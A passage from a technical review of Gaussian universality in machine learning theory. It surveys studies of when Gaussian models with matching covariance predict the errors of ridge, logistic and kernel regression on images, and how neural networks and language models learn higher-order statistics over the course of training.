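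Loureiro and colleagues first tested the model on generated images with more realistic labels. They trained a network to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes of real CIFAR10 photographs, with about 75% accuracy, and used it to label images from a dcGAN. The student's features came from a second network, trained on the generated images and saved at four stages of training. At every stage, the theory correctly predicted the classification error of logistic regression on these features. It also reproduced the odd result that features from the untrained network worked better than features from early in training.

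### From a real data set to a predicted learning curve

A real data set has labels but no teacher. It also has no generator to produce more samples, so Loureiro and colleagues estimated the averages from all the available images and then predicted the error of a student trained on a small subset. The procedure for ridge regression has four steps.

1. Compute the student's features **v** for every image, subtract their mean, and average the products of all pairs of features. This gives Ω.
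2. Average the squared labels. This gives ρ, which is 1 when the labels are +1 and −1.
3. Average the product of the label with each feature. This gives the covariance between the label and the student's features.
4. Solve the equations for each training-set size n.

These steps don't require choosing a teacher. Many combinations of teacher features and weights reproduce the same labels, but every linear teacher that does so gives the same learning curve. This is because a linear teacher enters the equations only through the variance of its output and the covariance of that output with **v**. If the teacher reproduces every label, its output on each image is the label, so steps 2 and 3 already give both quantities. When the two classes are equally common, step 3 amounts to taking half the difference between their average features.

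The predictions were accurate for ridge regression trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Loureiro and colleagues tried raw pixels, 1,953 random features, 1,953 features from a scattering transform (a fixed bank of image filters), and a kernel. The predicted curves followed the measured ones, including the double-descent peak.

On Fashion-MNIST, the task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. The features came from a network with 2,352 units in each hidden layer, saved before training and after 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data. The predictions held at each stage, although training changed the features a great deal. After 200 passes, the features' covariance matrix had rank 380, so the features varied in only 380 directions instead of 2,352.

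The theory stops matching the measured error when the training set approaches the size of the whole data set. In a test on 7,000 images of the digits 8 and 9, the theory predicted that the error would fall to zero, but the measured error levelled off. The theory predicted zero because a linear teacher can fit all 7,000 labels and a student with enough examples can recover it, but that teacher does not classify new digits perfectly. The procedure also uses the labels of the entire data set, so it shows which properties of the data determine a learning curve but cannot forecast the curve from a small training set alone.

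### Why ridge regression is the easy case

Digits and clothes are far from Gaussian, so the success of the Gaussian model needs an explanation. Ridge regression has an explicit solution. If V is the matrix whose rows are the training features, scaled by 1/√d, and **y** is the vector of labels, the fitted weights are

**w** = (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀ**y**.

With a linear teacher, **y** is a linear function of the teacher's features. Substituting **w** into the squared test error therefore gives an expression that depends only on the covariances in the training sample and in the whole population.

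The sample covariances do depend on the shape of the distribution, which is how heavy tails could raise the error in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. But random matrix theory shows that this dependence fades in high dimensions for many non-Gaussian distributions, as the eigenvalues of the sample covariance and the averages in the error formula converge to their values for Gaussian data. Loureiro and colleagues offer this as a heuristic argument, because the known theorems do not cover arbitrary features of real images.

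The classification error does depend on the shape of the output's distribution, because it measures how often the student's output has the wrong sign. Suppose that, for images with label +1, the output has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The average squared error on these images is then 1 whatever the shape of the distribution. But the output is negative for 16% of the images if its distribution is Gaussian, 21% if it is uniform, and 12% if it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

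Loureiro and colleagues kept the square loss on the MNIST parity task, so the fitted weights were exactly those of ridge regression. When they changed only the final step, taking the sign of the output, the theory no longer matched the measured error.

### Real photographs and generated ones

Logistic regression on real CIFAR10 images also departed from the theory. Loureiro and colleagues trained it on greyscale pixels to separate animals from other objects, once with real images and once with images from a dcGAN. The Gaussian predictions matched the measured error and training loss for the generated images but not for the real ones. The distribution of the student's output differed most from the predicted Gaussian in its tails.

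The experiment changed both the images and the source of their labels, so it doesn't show that generated images are more Gaussian than real ones. Humans had labelled the real images, whereas a trained network had labelled the generated ones. A network's labels are an exact function of features that the theory can use, which may not be true of human labels. Loureiro and colleagues left open whether a better choice of teacher would correct the prediction for real images.

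*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pesce and colleagues (2023) used labels from a teacher and still found that Gaussian predictions failed on CIFAR10 unless the images first passed through random features or a similar transformation. The images themselves are therefore probably part of the problem.

### One Gaussian for each class

A less drastic simplification replaces each class of images with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as that class. The resulting Gaussian mixture keeps the differences between classes that a single Gaussian for the whole data set loses. Ghane and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss had nearly the same error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as on the matching mixtures.

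Ghane and colleagues ran the same comparison on images from a diffusion model, a generator that starts from Gaussian noise and removes it in many small steps. Their model was trained at a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated 10,240 images for each of 20 classes and fitted one Gaussian per class. They trained separate linear classifiers on the images and on samples from the Gaussian mixture, with 128 to 4,096 training examples per class. The accuracies matched across this range for pairs of classes and for larger groups.

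Each image's label was the class the diffusion model was set to generate, so this test does not depend on an artificial teacher. However, the images were all generated, and Ghane and colleagues did not compare them with ImageNet photographs. The dcGAN results show that agreement on generated images does not always carry over to real ones.

Existing theorems do not explain the match. They require the variances along all principal directions to be of similar size, but the largest 1,000 variances within each class fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent between −1 and −1.4. The proofs rely on random fluctuations averaging out in high dimensions, which can fail when the variances are so unequal. For example, if a Gaussian vector has variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the mean of its squared length approaches 1.64 as dimensions are added, while the standard deviation approaches 1.47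 instead of becoming small relative to the mean.

Ghane and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. If every denoising step brings nearby images closer together, any quantity that changes smoothly with the image has a thin-tailed distribution, as it would for a Gaussian. They found that image norms shrink during generation, which is consistent with this, but the property would not prove that the errors match.

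Covariance also determines much of what diffusion models generate. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) compared images from trained diffusion models with those a linear denoiser produced from the same noise, and found they looked alike. The best linear denoiser depends only on the mean and covariance of the training images.

### Predicting kernel regression from pixel covariances

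The Gaussian covariate model requires the covariance of the student's features, and a kernel method can have very many features. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) needed only the covariance of the pixels in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They studied kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on many nonlinear features that the kernel defines. Its learning curve depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the principal components of those features, and on their eigenvalues.

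If the pixels were Gaussian, the eigenfunctions of a sufficiently wide kernel would be close to Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Let γᵢ be the variance of the pixels along the i-th principal direction and zᵢ the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. The polynomial with leading term z₁²z₃ then has an eigenvalue of about c₃γ₁²γ₃, where c₃ depends on the kernel and on the degree of the polynomial, here 3. The method needs fewer examples to learn a polynomial with a larger eigenvalue, so it learns low-degree functions of the high-variance directions first.

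Karkada and colleagues proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, then applied it to images. They measured the pixel covariance, used 80,000 labelled images to write the labels as a sum of the polynomials, and put both into a known formula for the error of kernel ridge regression. The predicted curves matched experiments on tasks such as separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even from odd numbers in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-5m images come from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR10, so SVHN is the stronger evidence about real photographs. On ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, the theory predicted how many examples kernel ridge regression needs to learn various polynomials. Predictions that treated the pixels as independent Gaussians were far less accurate.

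Loureiro and colleagues measured the covariance of the features after the nonlinearity. Karkada and colleagues instead derived it by treating the raw pixels as Gaussian, a stronger use of the Gaussian assumption. The approximation got worse from CIFAR10 to SVHN to MNIST to a table of mushroom characteristics, as the leading principal components looked less Gaussian. It also failed for narrow kernels. For the Laplace kernel, which has a sharp point where its two inputs coincide, the approximation worked only when the variance was spread over about 20 directions or more. On real labels, the predictions for this kernel were accurate only after rescaling all images to the same length.

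Loureiro and colleagues' Gaussian model worked well on MNIST but not on CIFAR10, whereas Karkada and colleagues found the opposite. These results do not conflict, because Loureiro and colleagues used measured feature covariances and squared error in their success on MNIST, while their failure on CIFAR10 concerned logistic regression. How well a Gaussian model works therefore depends on the learning method, the features and the error measure as well as the data set.

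The polynomial ordering also applied to neural networks that learn their own features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on single polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images. Training time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the predicted eigenvalue. For networks whose features barely change, the theory predicts that training time is proportional to one over the eigenvalue.

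### Features from large pretrained networks

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested ridge regression on features from much larger networks, ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. The features of an image were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter. Regression on these features came fairly close to the accuracy of training the whole network. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the classification error on CIFAR10 was 6.7% with regression and 4.3% with full training.

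With so many features, the sample covariance converges slowly to the population covariance, so estimating Ω from the data is unreliable. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem with generalised cross-validation, an estimator from 1978 that needs only the training set:

estimated test error = training error / [(1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + ω̂ᵢ)]².

The sum runs over the n training examples, and the ω̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, with zeros added if there are fewer than n. The bracket equals 1 − d_eff/n, with the effective dimension now calculated from the sample, so training and test error are related in the same way as in the Gaussian covariate model.

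The estimate was accurate across several image collections, a wide range of penalties and training-set sizes, and both random and pretrained networks. Common error bounds based on the size of the fitted weights did much worse, and some rose with more data while the true error fell. Wei and colleagues also found that the variances of pretrained features decay less favourably than those of random features, but that pretrained features still generalise better because the labels depend more on their high-variance directions.

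These predictions are for squared error, and almost all the evidence comes from images. There appear to be no comparable published tests on the internal representations of language models.

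## When is a Gaussian with the same covariance a poor substitute for the data?

Suppose two data sets have inputs with mean zero and identity covariance, and the label in both is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁. In the first data set, the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The second differs only in that x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A theory that replaces the inputs with a Gaussian of the same covariance makes the same predictions for both data sets.

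Suppose a linear student has a weight vector of length 1 whose overlap with the first coordinate direction is 0.95. Its output on a new example is 0.95x₁ + 0.31z, where z is a standard Gaussian that combines the other coordinates. On the Gaussian data, the perceptron formula gives an error of arccos(0.95)/π, or 10.1%. On the ±1 data, x₁ is always 1 or −1, so the student is wrong only when z has the opposite sign to x₁ and a magnitude above 3.04, which happens for 0.12% of examples.

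| Overlap | Error, Gaussian x₁ | Error, x₁ = ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 0.12% |

If the student predicted the value of x₁ instead of its sign, the mean squared error at an overlap of 0.95 would be 0.10 on both data sets. The classification errors differ because one non-Gaussian coordinate supplies most of the student's output, which violates the balance condition of the hidden manifold model. Whether training concentrates the weights on such a coordinate depends on the data, the labels and the loss.

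### Gaussian clusters

In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied inputs drawn from several Gaussian clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. A teacher with weights **θ**₀ labels the inputs, with noise of variance Δ, and the student minimises a convex loss plus a penalty. They calculated the errors with the replica method in the proportional limit, with α = n/d examples per dimension, and argued that an existing proof for a similar problem also applies to theirs.

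A single Gaussian gives the same training and test errors as the mixture if all clusters share one covariance and the teacher's weights **θ**₀ are uncorrelated with the cluster means. They must remain uncorrelated after the covariances and the penalty have reweighted the directions. The penalty must also be ridge, and the loss and teacher must treat positive and negative labels symmetrically. Under these conditions, training gives the student's weights no systematic component along the cluster means, so the means hardly shift its output. Random teacher weights meet the correlation condition because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any small set of fixed vectors.

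As the penalty goes to zero, the shared covariance stops mattering too, provided the best fit is unique. The errors are then the same as for independent Gaussian inputs, so the value of α at which a flat boundary can no longer separate the two classes is the same for the mixture as for Gaussian inputs.

### Clusters with different covariances

Pesce and colleagues' counterexample has two clusters. The first contains 80% of the examples and has variance 0.1 in one group of directions and 1.9 in the rest. The second contains the other 20% and has these variances swapped. With a linear teacher, the squared loss and a vanishing penalty, the training error for α > 1 is

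(α − 1)Δ/α,

exactly as for a single Gaussian, but the test error is different. If the two groups of directions are equally large, Δ = 1 and α = 2, Pesce and colleagues' equations give a training error of 0.5 in both cases. The test error is 2.37 for the mixture and 2.00 for the Gaussian.

The training error matches the Gaussian prediction because least squares can fit only the part of the noise that lies in a d-dimensional space. The residuals contain the noise from the other n − d dimensions, so their average square is Δ(n − d)/n = (α − 1)Δ/α. This holds for any inputs that span all d dimensions, so a correct prediction of the training error in this setting is no evidence that the data resemble a Gaussian.

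The test error depends on how evenly the variance in each direction is spread across the examples. In directions where the large cluster has variance 0.1, the small cluster supplies 83% of the total variance with 20% of the examples, so the student in effect learns about those directions from a smaller training set. A Gaussian with the same covariance can therefore give a different test error, even with the squared loss.

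### Targets that align with the cluster means

Equivalence can also fail when the clusters have the same covariance. Pesce and colleagues found this for two clusters with means ±**μ**/√d and identity covariance, and a linear teacher with weights **θ**₀. The ridge regression errors equal those for independent Gaussian inputs times a correction factor, whose distance from 1 is proportional to the squared correlation between **θ**₀ and **μ**. If the teacher is noise-free and **θ**₀ = **μ**, with squared length d, the test error is 0.281 for the mixture and 0.316 for the Gaussian at α = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.7, the values in their simulations.

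For ridge regression, this gap arises because a Gaussian with identity covariance leaves out the extra variance that the two means create along **μ**. A Gaussian with variance 2 in that direction also gives 0.281, because ridge regression and its squared error depend on the shape of the mixture only through its covariance here. Simulations of logistic regression showed a similar failure, but matching the full covariance does not generally fix it, because the two clusters give the student's output two peaks, as in the ±1 example.

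### Real images with artificial labels

Pesce and colleagues also tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR10. They replaced the real labels with ones generated by a random linear teacher, so the labels had no special relation to the classes. When they passed the images through 2,000 random features, the Gaussian formulas predicted training and test errors for both ridge and logistic regression. With a vanishing penalty, even the formulas for independent Gaussian inputs were accurate.

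The Gaussian predictions failed on raw CIFAR10 pixels, but least squares still had the predicted training error, as it must, and only its test error differed from the prediction. The same happened after a wavelet scattering transform or a projection with a Hadamard matrix. Pesce and colleagues suggest that the clusters in these images have different covariances and that random features make those covariances more alike. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not measure the cluster covariances.

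Real labels do correlate with the clusters, which seems to conflict with Loureiro and colleagues' accurate predictions for real MNIST labels. Pesce and colleagues' explanation is that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many linear teachers reproduce the labels exactly, and the least-squares teacher can be nearly uncorrelated with the cluster means. In their two-cluster model, a single Gaussian with such a teacher came very close to the mixture's error, even though the true labels were as strongly aligned with the means as possible.

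### Clusters that are not Gaussian themselves

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, allowed each cluster to be non-Gaussian and used the class itself as the label. Each input is a sum of p fixed direction vectors with random coefficients. A few coefficients are informative and have the form

z_k = y s_k + e_k,

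where y = ±1 is the class, s_k is the strength of the signal and e_k is noise of variance 1. The other coefficients are pure noise. The analysis assumes that all the noise terms are independent and symmetric with finite fourth moments, that the number of informative coefficients stays fixed as p grows, and that the informative directions are perpendicular to the rest. The substitute is again a mixture of one matching Gaussian per class.

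For smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty, Mai and Liao proved that the mixture gives the right training and test accuracy if and only if the noise in the informative coefficients is Gaussian. The shape of the noise in the uninformative coefficients doesn't matter, because the student's output averages over so many of them. For example, if a single informative coefficient has s = √2, as in some of their simulations, and its noise is ±1, then it equals 2.41 or 0.41 for one class and −2.41 or −0.41 for the other, so its sign always identifies the class. With Gaussian noise, the sign is wrong for 7.9% of examples.

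The corrected theory keeps the true distribution of the informative noise and replaces only the rest with a Gaussian. On a fresh example, the student's output behaves like

y m + σz + Σ_k ψ_k e_k,

where z is standard Gaussian and the sum runs over the informative coefficients. The constants m, σ and ψ_k come from a closed system of equations similar to the one for Gaussian mixtures.

A substitute can also produce the right classifier while predicting the wrong accuracy. Mai and Liao showed that, with the squared loss, a classifier trained on the Gaussian mixture is as accurate on real test data as one trained on the real data, because the equations for its weights contain only the means and variances of the noise. A squared-loss classifier therefore cannot exploit the shape of the informative noise. In a simulation with 800 examples in 200 dimensions and ±1 noise in one informative coefficient,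 logistic regression was more accurate than the squared-loss classifier, even with the best penalty for each. It had no advantage on the matching Gaussian mixture, where the squared loss is known to be optimal.

Mai and Liao checked these predictions on pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, with 512 training images. For classes 4 and 5 (coats and sandals), the leading principal components are highly asymmetric, and accuracy on the images differed from accuracy on the Gaussian mixture for all three losses. When they tested on real images, training on Gaussian samples instead of images made practically no difference with the squared loss, but did make a difference with the logistic and squared hinge losses. For classes 3 and 7 (dresses and sneakers), whose components are close to Gaussian, the Gaussian substitute worked much better with every loss. The agreement that Ghane and colleagues describe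 between images and one Gaussian per class may therefore depend on the choice of classes and loss.

### When examples grow as the square of the dimension

The Gaussian substitute can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian, if the student uses nonlinear features of them. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* studies random features of d independent Gaussian inputs, with the numbers of features and examples both proportional to d² instead of d. There are d(d + 1)/2 different quadratic terms in d inputs. When the number of examples is proportional to d, the student cannot learn these terms and they act as noise, but it can learn them when the number is proportional to d².

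Suppose the label depends on the input only through one direction **u**, and write g = **u**·**x**. The student then learns a multiple of (g² − 1)/√2, and the rest of its output is roughly Gaussian. The function (g² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is negative 68% of the time and never falls below −0.71. If the target is instead a random quadratic polynomial, its weight is spread over all the quadratic terms, and the sum of these many small contributions is close to Gaussian.

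The paper compares these two kinds of target in simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples. The targets were chosen to have the same Gaussian substitute, so the plain theory predicts the same learning curve for both. For the random polynomial, that prediction was right for every combination of squared or hinge loss in training and squared or classification error in testing. For the single-direction target, it was right only with squared loss in training and squared error in testing.

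The proposed repair, a conditional Gaussian model, keeps g and g² − 1 as they are in the features and replaces everything else with a Gaussian that has the right covariance. If the label depends on s directions, the model has s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian components, however large d is, so the equations remain solvable. The paper proves that this model gives the correct training and test errors for polynomial activation functions and smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty. In classification with a single-direction target, the corrected theory gives a decision boundary made of two hyperplanes, which the plain Gaussian model does not. When the label has no linear component of this kind, the conditional model reduces to the plain one.

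### Performance, scores and fitted weights

Researchers have used "Gaussian universality" for several different claims. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three of them for students that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty:

- Performance equivalence means that the error is the same as for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance.
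- Score equivalence means that the student's output on a fresh example has a Gaussian distribution.
- Equivalence of the fitted weights means that the weights themselves, which vary with the random training set, have a Gaussian distribution.

The third is different from Mai and Liao's result about classifiers, which compares weights from two data sets.

A Gaussian substitute can predict the test error correctly even when the student's outputs are not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues simulated a student trained on 50 examples, each with 30 independent two-peaked inputs. When the student was trained with squared error alone, the Gaussian substitute predicted the test error correctly, although the outputs were visibly non-Gaussian. When they mixed in some absolute error, the prediction failed.

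For the general case, they derive a corrected distribution for the student's output on a fresh input **x**:

output ≈ **x**·**w̄** + κz,

where **w̄** is the average of the fitted weights over training sets, z is an independent standard Gaussian and κ measures how much the training set's randomness affects the output. The output is Gaussian exactly when **x**·**w̄** is. The ±1 example fits this formula if **w̄** points along the first coordinate, since **x**·**w̄** then takes only two values. If the inputs are a structured signal plus independent Gaussian noise, any non-Gaussian part of the output must come from the signal.

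This theory covers far more distributions than the other corrections, but its foundations are weaker. It relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, and its formula for the output assumes the fitted weights are Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample to that assumption in the proportional limit. The theory also requires smooth functions of a single example to fluctuate little. Pesce and colleagues' unequal clusters violate this requirement because an input's length within one group of directions depends strongly on its cluster. So although these clusters break performance equivalence for ridge regression with a linear teacher, they don't contradict Yaakoubi and colleagues' derivation of it. On MNIST, Yaakoubi and colleagues found that assuming Gaussian outputs gave the wrong test performance.

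### Training the features

The conditional Gaussian model has random, untrained features. Pesce and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Ba and colleagues that Gaussian equivalence still holds after a few gradient steps on the first-layer weights but fails after many.

Training turns the weights towards the directions that determine the label. In 1,000 dimensions, a hidden unit with a random weight vector of length 1 has an overlap of about 0.03 with a given direction **u**, so **u**·**x** accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of the unit's pre-activation. If training raises the overlap to 0.5 in many units at once, the share in each becomes 25%. Their activations then all contain nonlinear functions of **u**·**x**. When the output layer adds them up, these shared parts reinforce one another instead of averaging out, so the sum is no longer Gaussian.

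The size of the resulting error depends on the task, since Loureiro and colleagues' Gaussian predictions stayed accurate for trained features of generated images.

### Fixed features for which equivalence holds

Proofs of equivalence cover many kinds of features that do not change during training. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, the early theorems required features with independent coordinates, and later ones removed that restriction. The theorems now cover random features, for a broad class of losses, when the numbers of features, examples and dimensions grow in proportion. They also cover certain neural tangent features (the output derivatives that Wei and colleagues used) for networks with random weights. For Gaussian mixtures, equivalence holds when the labels are random.

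Ridge regression has the widest guarantees. For inputs on a sphere, theorems cover kernels and random features with arbitrary targets, even when the number of examples grows as a higher power of the dimension. The simulations with d² examples show how much these guarantees depend on squared error.

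## What do networks learn from statistics beyond the covariance?

When a Gaussian substitute predicts the wrong error, the trained model is usually exploiting something that the mean and covariance leave out. Theorists describe this remainder with cumulants. For a single variable x with mean zero, the second, third and fourth cumulants are

κ₂ = E[x²],  κ₃ = E[x³],  κ₄ = E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])².

The p-th cumulant of a random variable x, written κ_p, is the coefficient of ξᵖ/p! in the expansion of log E[exp(ξx)] in powers of ξ. The second cumulant is the variance. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, κ₃ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and κ₄ = E[x⁴] − 3 is the excess kurtosis, which is positive for heavy tails and negative for two separate peaks. A standard Gaussian has E[x⁴] = 3, so its κ₄ is zero, and all other cumulants of a Gaussian above the second are zero too.

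| Variable with mean 0 and variance 1 | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0 | −2 |
| 2 with probability 1/5, otherwise −1/2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0 | 3 |

A joint cumulant measures dependence within a group of variables and is zero if the group splits into two independent parts. For three variables with mean zero, the joint cumulant is E[x₁x₂x₃]. In the earlier example of two coin tosses and their product, it is 1, although all the covariances are zero.

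High-order cumulants are too numerous to measure one by one. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, which gives about 4.7 million distinct covariances and 3.7 trillion fourth-order cumulants. Researchers also cannot build a distribution with a chosen skewness and no cumulants beyond the third. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, cite a theorem that either all of a distribution's cumulants beyond the second are zero or infinitely many are nonzero.

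### Adjusting the cumulants of artificial data

Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, built a generator whose cumulants can be adjusted. It turns a Gaussian latent vector **z** into an input x = Wσ(F**z**), where W and F are matrices and σ is a sum of Hermite polynomials,

σ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1) + c₃(z³ − 3z) + …

With only c₀ and c₁, the output is Gaussian. Adding c₂ makes it skewed. Adding c₃ instead changes the kurtosis but keeps the output symmetric. A single coefficient can change more than one cumulant. If W and F are identity matrices and the sum stops at c₂, each input value has variance c₁² + 2c₂² and third cumulant 6c₁²c₂ + 8c₂³, so changing c₂ alters both.

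Üre and colleagues state that ℓ + 1 coefficients can produce any ℓ + 1 target cumulants, but some targets are impossible. Their proof matches the number of equations to the number of unknowns, and polynomial equations can lack real solutions even when those numbers match. For example, no choice of c₀, c₁ and c₂ gives mean 0, variance 1 and a skewness above 2√2 (about 2.83).

In their main experiment, a two-layer network with 512 hidden units learned to tell generated inputs from standard Gaussian noise in 128 dimensions. During training, they tested it on fresh generated inputs and on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The network relied on the mean and covariance first and on the higher cumulants later. The same happened when they fitted the generator to pictures of T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST and varied its coefficients.

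This comparison separates the mean and covariance from all higher-order statistics, so it cannot show whether a network learns skewness before kurtosis. In the first experiment, W and F were identity matrices, so the input values were independent and only their individual distributions were non-Gaussian.

### Clones of real images

Earlier work by Refinetti and colleagues gives stronger evidence about real data. They made several "clones" of CIFAR10, artificial training sets that reproduce some of its statistics. One clone replaced each class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The more accurate clones came from trained image generators, because no distribution has the third or fourth cumulant as its last nonzero one. For one clone, they trained a separate GAN on each class. They used Wasserstein GANs because ordinary GANs produced attractive images with the wrong covariance.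 The most accurate clone was CIFAR-5m, the collection of diffusion-model images that Karkada and colleagues also used.

They then trained copies of a ResNet-18 from the same initial weights, one on CIFAR10 and one on each clone, and tested all of them on real CIFAR10 images.

| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | about 50 |
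| Wasserstein GANs | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the ResNet learned nothing from the real images that it could not have learned from class means and covariances. But by the end of training, removing the higher cumulants from the training images lowered the test accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

A perceptron trained on two rectangular clouds of points shows how such an order can arise. Refinetti and colleagues expanded its training equations in powers of the weighted sum of the inputs. The first, lowest-order term contains only the class means, and it turns the weights towards the difference between them. The second adds the covariance within each class, which moves the weights towards the best classifier for Gaussian classes. The third adds nothing new in this example because of a symmetry between the classes. The fourth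 contains the fourth cumulant and moves the decision boundary towards the one that separates the rectangles perfectly.

The perceptron's boundary stays linear throughout, so learning more complicated statistics is different from learning more complicated functions. Students in the hidden manifold model learned more complicated functions.

This expansion assumes small weights, so the order might result from starting with small random weights. But a ResNet-18 that started with large, correlated weights from pretraining on ImageNet went through the same stages on CIFAR10. So did a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On CIFAR100, Refinetti and colleagues could test only the Gaussian clone. It matched the real data early in training for two small networks, but only very briefly for deeper ones.

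The two generator-based clones differ from the Gaussian one at every higher order at once, so the experiment does not show that networks learn the third, fourth and fifth cumulants strictly in that order. These two clones' cumulants probably also differ from those of CIFAR10, yet accuracy matched for a thousand steps or more. Refinetti and colleagues therefore suggest that only part of each cumulant influences the network at that stage.

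In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, changing each image as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR10 images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Another test used samples that matched each class's low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on samples that matched only the first-order statistics than on samples that also matched the covariance. Accuracy later fell, often below chance, as the networks came to depend on structure that the samples lacked. Model size made little difference.

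### The same question for text

For text, the frequencies of words and word sequences correspond to moments. Belrose and colleagues represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The product of the entry for "the" at one position and the entry for "dog" at the next is 1 if the text there is "the dog" and 0 otherwise, so its average is the frequency of "the dog". They proved that such frequencies contain the same information as the moments of the vectors.

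Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints, on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It rose until about step 1,000, as with images, but then fell again, probably because of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text it is given without changing its weights. In the largest model, later checkpoints' predictions improved over the course of the random text. Belrose and colleagues regard this as correlational evidence.

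Counting word combinations soon becomes impractical as they get longer. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) instead cloned text with a simplified transformer that limits how many tokens can interact directly. This transformer squares its values between layers, and each squaring doubles the number of tokens that can be multiplied together. With n layers, a product can involve 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokens besides the one being predicted, so the highest order of interaction is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which is 3, 9 and 33 for two, four and six layers.

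Rende and colleagues trained a standard four-layer BERT model, which predicts masked words, on simple children's stories and tested it on the clones. Its loss was the same on all of them for about 6,000 steps. The loss improved little after 10,000 steps on the third-order clone and stopped improving after about 30,000 on the ninth-order clone. On the 33rd-order clone, it was still falling when training ended at about 100,000 steps. A small GPT model trained to predict the next word followed the same order. Transformers trained on text from random grammars do too, learning correlations over increasingly long distances.

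An interaction of order three is a term in the logarithm of a sentence's probability that involves three tokens. It differs from a third cumulant, because even pairwise interactions can produce cumulants of every order. The clones are also imperfect samples. Rende and colleagues made them by repeatedly replacing words in 620 real stories and could not rule out that traces of the originals remained. The loss on the clones was similar after 20 and 70 rounds of replacement, which suggests that such traces had little effect.

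### How many examples does a hidden higher-order signal need?

Clone experiments show when a network begins to use higher cumulants, but not how much data it needs to find them. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, studied this with a task in which the covariance is useless. Inputs in one class are independent standard Gaussians in d dimensions. Inputs in the other class look the same in every direction except a hidden one, **u**, along which they equal

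(√β g + z)/√(1 + β).

Here g is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is standard Gaussian, and β sets the strength of the signal. Dividing by √(1 + β) keeps the variance at 1, so both classes have the same mean and covariance. For β = 10, the component along **u** is about 0.95g + 0.30z, and its fourth cumulant is −1.65. A histogram along **u** would show two clear peaks, so the difficulty is finding **u**.

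Székely and colleagues proved that no method can reliably distinguish the two distributions with far fewer than d examples. In small simulations, a search through every candidate direction began to succeed at about d examples. This search is impractical in high dimensions because there are 2ᵈ candidates when every entry of **u** is ±1. For algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of d, they found that about d² examples are necessary. This lower bound depends on a widely used but unproven conjecture that low-degree polynomials of the data detect such signals as well as any fast algorithm can. When d = 1,000, the two requirements are about a thousand and a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

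They compared this signal with an easier one, in which the inputs are Gaussian but have variance 1 + β along **u**.

| Learner | Signal in the covariance | Signal in the fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|
| Best fast algorithm | about d | about d² |
| Trained two-layer network | about d | about d² |
| Fixed random features | about d² | still guessing at d² |

Trained networks therefore need about as many examples as the best fast algorithms. With about d² examples, random features can represent only quadratic functions of the input, as in the earlier experiments on Gaussian equivalence. They miss this signal because detecting it takes a fourth-degree polynomial. The network results come from simulations rather than a proof.

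### Correlated latent variables

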